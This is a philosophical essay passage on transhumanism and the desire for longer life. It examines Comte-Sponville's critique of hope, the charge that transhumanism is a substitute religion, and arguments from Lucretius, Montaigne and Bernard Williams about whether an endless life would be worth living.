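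The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois also defended a humanist transhumanism. *Visages du trans/posthumanisme à la lumière de la question de l'humanisme* (Hottois, 2015) traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 used it as another name for his "evolutionary humanism". Huxley wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and relied mainly on education and psychology. But in the same passage he expected a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct human relative, which is hard to reconcile with man remaining man.

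Comte-Sponville's objection does apply to moderate transhumanism, because Hottois himself defines transhumanism as encouraging voluntary enhancement "indefinitely". Each step might be small and welcome, and none need look like the end of humanity, yet together they could produce the new species that posthumanists hope for. Ferry distinguishes his programme from immortality, but an age limit of 150 would seem arbitrary once people were reaching it in good health. This is a reason to think about where enhancement should stop, without refusing the first step.

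In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, Hottois (2013) argues that transhumanism, properly understood, is a progressive humanism, but warns that people could apply its evolutionary ideas blindly and brutally and end up in an inhuman, "barbarous" world. Comte-Sponville uses the same word for what he fears. Hottois sets aside critics who reject enhancement absolutely, but takes seriously the ethical, social and political objections of people who sympathise with it. Comte-Sponville does not share that sympathy, but he raises the same kind of objection when he asks who decides and who benefits.

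### Which enhancements should people refuse?

Comte-Sponville says the matter belongs to morality and law, but he gives legislators no rule for deciding what to forbid. A ban would also need more justification than a personal refusal, because it would bind adults who want the treatment and do not share Montaigne's idea of a good life.

Comte-Sponville endorses Besnier's wish to restore the value of vulnerability and preserve the unity of the human species. Vulnerability is not much use as a test of which treatments to oppose, because vaccines reduce it and he doesn't object to them. Unity is more helpful, because it would count against treatments that divided humanity into an enhanced class and a class of "chimpanzees". But that objection would disappear if everyone could have the treatment, and Huxley wanted humanity as a whole to transcend itself.

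Montaigne's refusal of Epimenides's drug suggests a better test, although Comte-Sponville does not propose it. People could ask whether an enhancement would help them live a human life or would take away part of what makes that life good. Better hearing in old age and many more years of health would pass this test, while a drug that abolished appetite or a device that ended conversation would fail.

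The test helps less with a drug that would let people love as much as before but stop them grieving. Grief is painful, and ending pain is one of the oldest aims of medicine. But someone who could lose a child and feel nothing might not have loved in the way we now understand love. People would have to know whether grief is a defect in human life or part of living well before they could decide about the drug.

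## Is transhumanism a substitute for religion, and what does Comte-Sponville offer instead?

For most of history, people who wanted to live forever looked to religion. Critics of transhumanism often argue that its followers have the same hope but look to technology to fulfill it. This criticism would fit Comte-Sponville's view that people live better with less hope of any kind, but in the 2023 booklet his guest, Besnier, makes it.

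### The comparison with the Gnostics

In Besnier's view, doing away with birth, suffering and death would mean doing away with human beings. He compares transhumanists with the Gnostics, religious sects of the first two centuries of Christianity. The Gnostics believed that a clumsy or malevolent creator had botched the world, so people were born unfinished and sickly and had to die. They hoped knowledge (*gnosis* in Greek) would prepare for the arrival of a good god who would remake it. Besnier thinks transhumanists look for a similar salvation in the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to change everything. He ends his lecture by attributing a "soft religiosity" to the devotees of posthumanism, who have lost confidence in humanity.

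Besnier suggests that the comparison between transhumanism and Gnosticism is worth exploring but does not develop it. A doctor who treats arthritis thinks the patient's body is worth repairing, whereas the Gnostics thought nobody should have had such a body at all. The transhumanist dislike of birth that Besnier describes is closer to the Gnostic view. But the Gnostics expected a god outside the material world to rescue them, while many transhumanists believe only in the material world and expect human beings to rescue themselves.

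Comte-Sponville does not call transhumanism a religion in his foreword or in the discussion. His closest remark is about Marxism, in his interview with Charles. He said that in the 1950s and 1960s Marxism could seem to have replaced the great religions, because it gave people ready-made answers and spared them from looking for their own. People later made a similar mistake about the human sciences, looking to psychoanalysis to learn how to be happy when its purpose is only to cure illness. One can infer from these remarks about other movements that transhumanism would become a substitute religion if people looked to biology to learn what to live for as well as how to live longer.

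### What transhumanists believe

Calheiros (2019), in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, studied transhumanists' own writings and found much that sounds religious. They call the change they hope for "transcendence". In 1999 Max More, one of the movement's founders, wrote a letter to Mother Nature proposing amendments to the human constitution, including an end to the "tyranny" of ageing and death. Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six stages, in the last of which the universe wakes up. Calheiros sees a close parallel with the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected human minds to join in a collective consciousness and reach a divine "Omega point". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a leading transhumanist, has disputed Teilhard's influence, but Kurzweil describes the Singularity as an essentially spiritual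 undertaking.

These hopes also contradict each other. Transhumanists tend to be individualists who want more control over their lives, yet some of them hope to merge into a global mind, which would probably leave no separate individual to enjoy it.

Even so, Calheiros thinks it too simple to call transhumanism a religion of technology. Transhumanists do not agree that they belong to one, and the dream of a global mind is less common than the hope of combining human beings with artificial intelligence. Calheiros prefers the sociologist Georg Simmel's term "religiosity", a trusting attitude towards something greater than oneself, which people can direct at God, art, their country or science. On this view, transhumanists have a secular faith that technology will transform humanity and save it from death. The description seems fair, but Simmel's term is so broad that it also covers a patriot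 or a devoted musician, and someone can have religiosity in this sense without believing anything false.

A transhumanist could reply that a medical aim is not a faith because, unlike the promise of a life after death, it can be tested. If a trial shows that a drug against ageing does not work, researchers have to try something else.

This reply works well for a particular drug, but less well for the general promise that science will defeat death. Putting a date on the promise helps only a little. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by 1844, and when that did not happen, some of his followers reinterpreted the prophecy and founded new churches. How people respond to failure is what matters. An investor who gives up on a treatment after three failed trials is treating it as a hypothesis, while someone who keeps moving the date of the Singularity without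 losing confidence is treating it more like an article of faith.

The history of the idea does not settle the question either. Beaubœuf (2020), in *Salut et technique*, asks how a religious belief in defeating death became a scientific programme. Even if the programme began that way, it could still succeed, just as chemistry succeeded after growing partly out of alchemy. Some versions of transhumanism also contain little prophecy. Hottois (2015), in *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme*, sets short-term predictions aside and finds that transhumanism has all the dimensions of a philosophy. The charge of substitute religion is therefore much more convincing against people who are waiting for the Singularity than against Luc Ferry, who wants more decades of good health.

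### What is wrong with hoping?

Comte-Sponville's objection to religious promises would apply to technological ones even if transhumanism were not a religion. In *Le Bonheur, désespérément* (2000), a short book based on a lecture, he defines hoping as desiring without enjoying, without knowing and without being able. We hope for what we do not have. We also hope only when we do not know the outcome, so a man can hope that his friend's operation went well yesterday if he has not heard the result. And we hope for what does not depend on us. When something does depend on us, we can act, and he calls that willing.

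He does not apply this definition to transhumanism in the booklet, but the promise of endless life fits all three parts of it. Suppose a man of fifty reads that science will defeat ageing in time to save him. He does not have the extra centuries and cannot know whether he will get them. Unless he works in the field or pays for research, he can do almost nothing to bring them closer. A biologist who tests a drug is acting on what she wants, so Comte-Sponville's analysis counts against waiting for science to save us but not against doing the research.

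Hope also brings fear, an idea Comte-Sponville takes from Spinoza, who held that neither exists without the other, since anyone who is unsure of getting something can also fear not getting it. *Mortality, Meaning, and the End of Philosophy* (Papademas, 2026) describes how this might work in a world without ageing. People who expected to live forever but could still die in an accident might become so cautious that they never swam in the sea or crossed a mountain, because no pleasure would seem worth risking an infinite future for.

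Hope is not always so harmful. It helps patients persist with unpleasant treatment, and people can enjoy their work while looking forward to a long retirement. Comte-Sponville recommends learning to know, act and love a little more, so that happiness depends less on hope. He does not tell anyone to stop hoping, which would be useless advice to the parents of a sick child.

In *L'Esprit de l'athéisme*, Comte-Sponville also finds it suspicious that Christian belief matches our wishes so well. We want above all not to die, to be reunited with the people we have lost, and to be loved, and Christianity promises all of this. He follows Freud, who defined an illusion as a belief that comes from our wishes. He admits that an illusion in this sense might still be true, but he thinks such a belief is the sort of thing people would have invented.

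The promise that technology will end death matches the first of these wishes, and sometimes also the second, when it includes digital copies of the dead. It deserves the same suspicion, although this too is an inference from his argument about God. But the suspicion only means that people should ask for better evidence than they might be inclined to accept. Patients with pneumonia badly wanted something like penicillin to exist, and once doctors had shown that it worked by giving it to patients, that wish was no longer a reason for doubt.

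### Tragic wisdom

Comte-Sponville offers a way of living without these promises. He calls it despair, but he uses the French word *désespoir* to mean the absence of hope, not misery. Someone in ordinary despair still wants what he has given up expecting, while someone who has reached Comte-Sponville's despair no longer needs to expect anything because he is busy with what he has. Tragic wisdom is being happy in this way while knowing that you will lose everything you love.

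Comte-Sponville told Charles that it is a mistake to hope even for wisdom. Readers who think they would be happy if only they were wise have put happiness off once more. He likes to quote the Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna, who taught that people are still in samsara, the cycle of ordinary suffering, as long as they distinguish it from nirvana. He says, "Le salut, c'est ici et maintenant" (salvation is here and now). In practice, wisdom begins with accepting that real life is difficult, and means getting a little more joy, serenity, love and courage out of it.

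Comte-Sponville keeps the religious word "salvation", so a transhumanist could accuse him of offering a substitute religion. He saw this danger himself, and agreed with Charles that philosophy had become a new hope for some of its readers. But the salvation he offers does not depend on any future event, so it can disappoint people only by being too modest.

Tragic wisdom is not gloomy, either. In his dictionary, Comte-Sponville writes about Democritus, the Greek materialist whom the ancients remembered for his cheerfulness. Montaigne preferred Democritus's laughter at the human condition to Heraclitus's weeping over it. According to Lucretius, Democritus chose to die in extreme old age when he felt his memory failing.

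The death of other people is a harder test. Comte-Sponville, who had lost a daughter, told Charles he was glad when bereaved parents said his writing on mourning had helped them. He does not suggest that wisdom makes such a loss painless.

### Lucretius and Montaigne

Lucretius gives the classic reply to people who want more time. At the end of the third book of *On the Nature of Things*, he argues that a longer life does not shorten the time we will be dead. However many generations we outlive, death will still be eternal, and someone who dies today will be dead for no less time than someone who died years ago.

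Lucretius is right that living two hundred years longer would not shorten death, which is eternal. This is a reply to people who want to escape death, but most people who want to live longer want time for things like seeing their grandchildren grow up or learning the piano. Two hundred more years would give them that time, so his argument doesn't apply to them.

A second argument of his concerns the time before we were born. Lauria, in *Mort*, an entry in a French philosophical encyclopedia, illustrates it by noting that we missed the banquets of the Middle Ages and the first night of *Hamlet*, and hardly anyone minds. Death will return us to the same non-existence, so we should not mind that either. The most influential reply is that people care more about the future than the past. For example, they would rather have had a pain yesterday than have one tomorrow. Lauria wonders whether this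 preference is rational. A simpler objection to the Epicurean view is that death deprives us of love, friendship and knowledge that we would otherwise have had. If so, death can be bad for us even though we never feel it.

Montaigne changed his mind about how to face death. In "To philosophise is to learn to die", an early chapter of the *Essays* (I, 20), he recommends thinking about death constantly so that it loses its strangeness. He has Nature tell mankind that an everlasting life would be much harder to bear than the one she has given them, and that they would curse her if she had deprived them of death. She reminds them that the centaur Chiron refused immortality when his father Saturn, the god of time, told him what it involved.

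By the time Montaigne wrote "Of Physiognomy" (III, 12), he had watched peasants who had read no philosophy die of plague around his home, many of them calmly. He had come to think that people spoil their lives by worrying about death, and that nature will teach anyone who does not know how to die when the moment comes. He wrote that death is the end of life but not its goal. Comte-Sponville quotes the next chapter, on living well, against the transhumanists.

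### Would an endless life be worth living?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave a modern argument for the view that Montaigne had put into Nature's mouth. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discusses a play by Karel Čapek about a woman named Elina Makropulos. An elixir has kept her at forty-two for three hundred years, and everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened. She is bored and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose.

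Williams thinks any immortal person would face a dilemma. If her character stayed the same, she would run out of things that mattered to her. If it changed enough to give her new interests, she would have less and less reason to regard the person enjoying them as herself.

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied that many pleasures, as Lauria explains, do not run out, so we could enjoy art, love and friendship forever. An immortal life would still contain setbacks, so it need not become a monotonous series of successes. Other defenders of immortality suggest that people could divide their lives into chapters, or even erase old memories. Papademas answers that this concedes the argument, because people would then be recreating the limits that death now provides.

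Fischer seems right that boredom is not inevitable. A man who has heard the same Schubert sonata a hundred times may love it more than he did at first. But Lauria notes that some people are already jaded at fifty, and nobody has experienced a marriage that lasted ten thousand years.

Williams's argument is about a life that never ends, and few transhumanists need such a life. Calheiros reports that they speak of "amortality", a greatly extended life in good health that an accident could still end. Someone who grew tired of such a life would not be trapped in it. Even if boredom were certain at nine hundred, that would be no reason to die at eighty-five. Williams thought that death is usually an evil, because it cuts off the projects that give people a reason to go on living, but that it could also come too late.

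Papademas makes the more ambitious claim that philosophy itself presupposes mortality. Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedo*, calls philosophy a practice for dying, and Papademas argues that the prospect of death has shaped philosophy's questions about meaning, value and the good life ever since. If they never died, people could always postpone their projects. Papademas borrows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's comparison of life to a party. If the party ends at midnight, the guests have a reason to dance now, but if it never ends they might as well come tomorrow. Papademas thinks the damage would begin even if people still died, once they saw death as a technical obstacle instead of a limit that defines their lives.

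However, people would still face deadlines if they never died. A child is three years old for only a year, and a father who lived forever could still miss it. Philosophers would also still ask whether we have free will and what we can know. If some of their other questions disappeared, that would not obviously be a reason to keep dying, just as nobody thinks we should keep disease so that doctors have something to study.

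Comte-Sponville could hardly accept the argument as it stands. He told Charles that the aim of philosophy is happiness and that people need philosophy most when they are unhappy. If long-lived people were happy enough to do without philosophy, it would have achieved its aim. Papademas also cites Montaigne's early chapter on learning to die, but Comte-Sponville follows the later Montaigne, who had come to think that philosophers make too much of death.

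### A virtue of necessity?

Tragic wisdom may seem less wise if death becomes avoidable. A writer on the website Big Think points out that earlier atheists did not think anyone could escape mortality. They learned to live beyond hope and fear because they had to die, but not dying would still have been better for them, since "dead men don't philosophize".

Philosophers who could not live forever may have decided that they would not have enjoyed it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Comte-Sponville's argument about wishful belief also applies to them. A person who has to die would be relieved to learn that immortality is tedious, so that belief deserves suspicion too. Comte-Sponville himself concedes that it is less and less true that people cannot go beyond human limits.

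Comte-Sponville can answer that death remains certain, since fires and bullets would still kill people who never aged. People would therefore still need to accept death sooner or later, but this does not show that anyone should accept it at ninety.

A better answer is that accepting death is different from judging it good. Someone who accepts death stops letting it spoil their life, but they need not think that people are better off for dying or that a world without death would be worse. The fox in the fable was wrong to call the grapes sour, because he could have gone without them cheerfully and still admitted that they were probably sweet.

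Comte-Sponville's writings and remarks support acceptance. He counts the wish not to die among our strongest and does not call it foolish. He described wisdom to Charles as accepting life's difficulties without pretending that they are good for us. In the foreword he praises living a human life well but does not praise dying. Montaigne's Nature judges death good when she calls endless life unbearable, but Comte-Sponville does not quote her there.

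The objection does not refute tragic wisdom understood as acceptance, but such wisdom gives nobody a reason to refuse a longer life. People who have accepted that they will die still take antibiotics. Comte-Sponville's distinction between hoping and willing gives no such reason either, because as the length of life comes to depend on us, it becomes something to decide rather than hope for. If a doctor had been able to restore his memory, Democritus could have taken the treatment and gone on laughing, and he would not have been wrong to accept death before. To persuade him to refuse, Comte-Sponville would have to show that a life of ordinary length is better than a longer one, and his account of hope does not show that.
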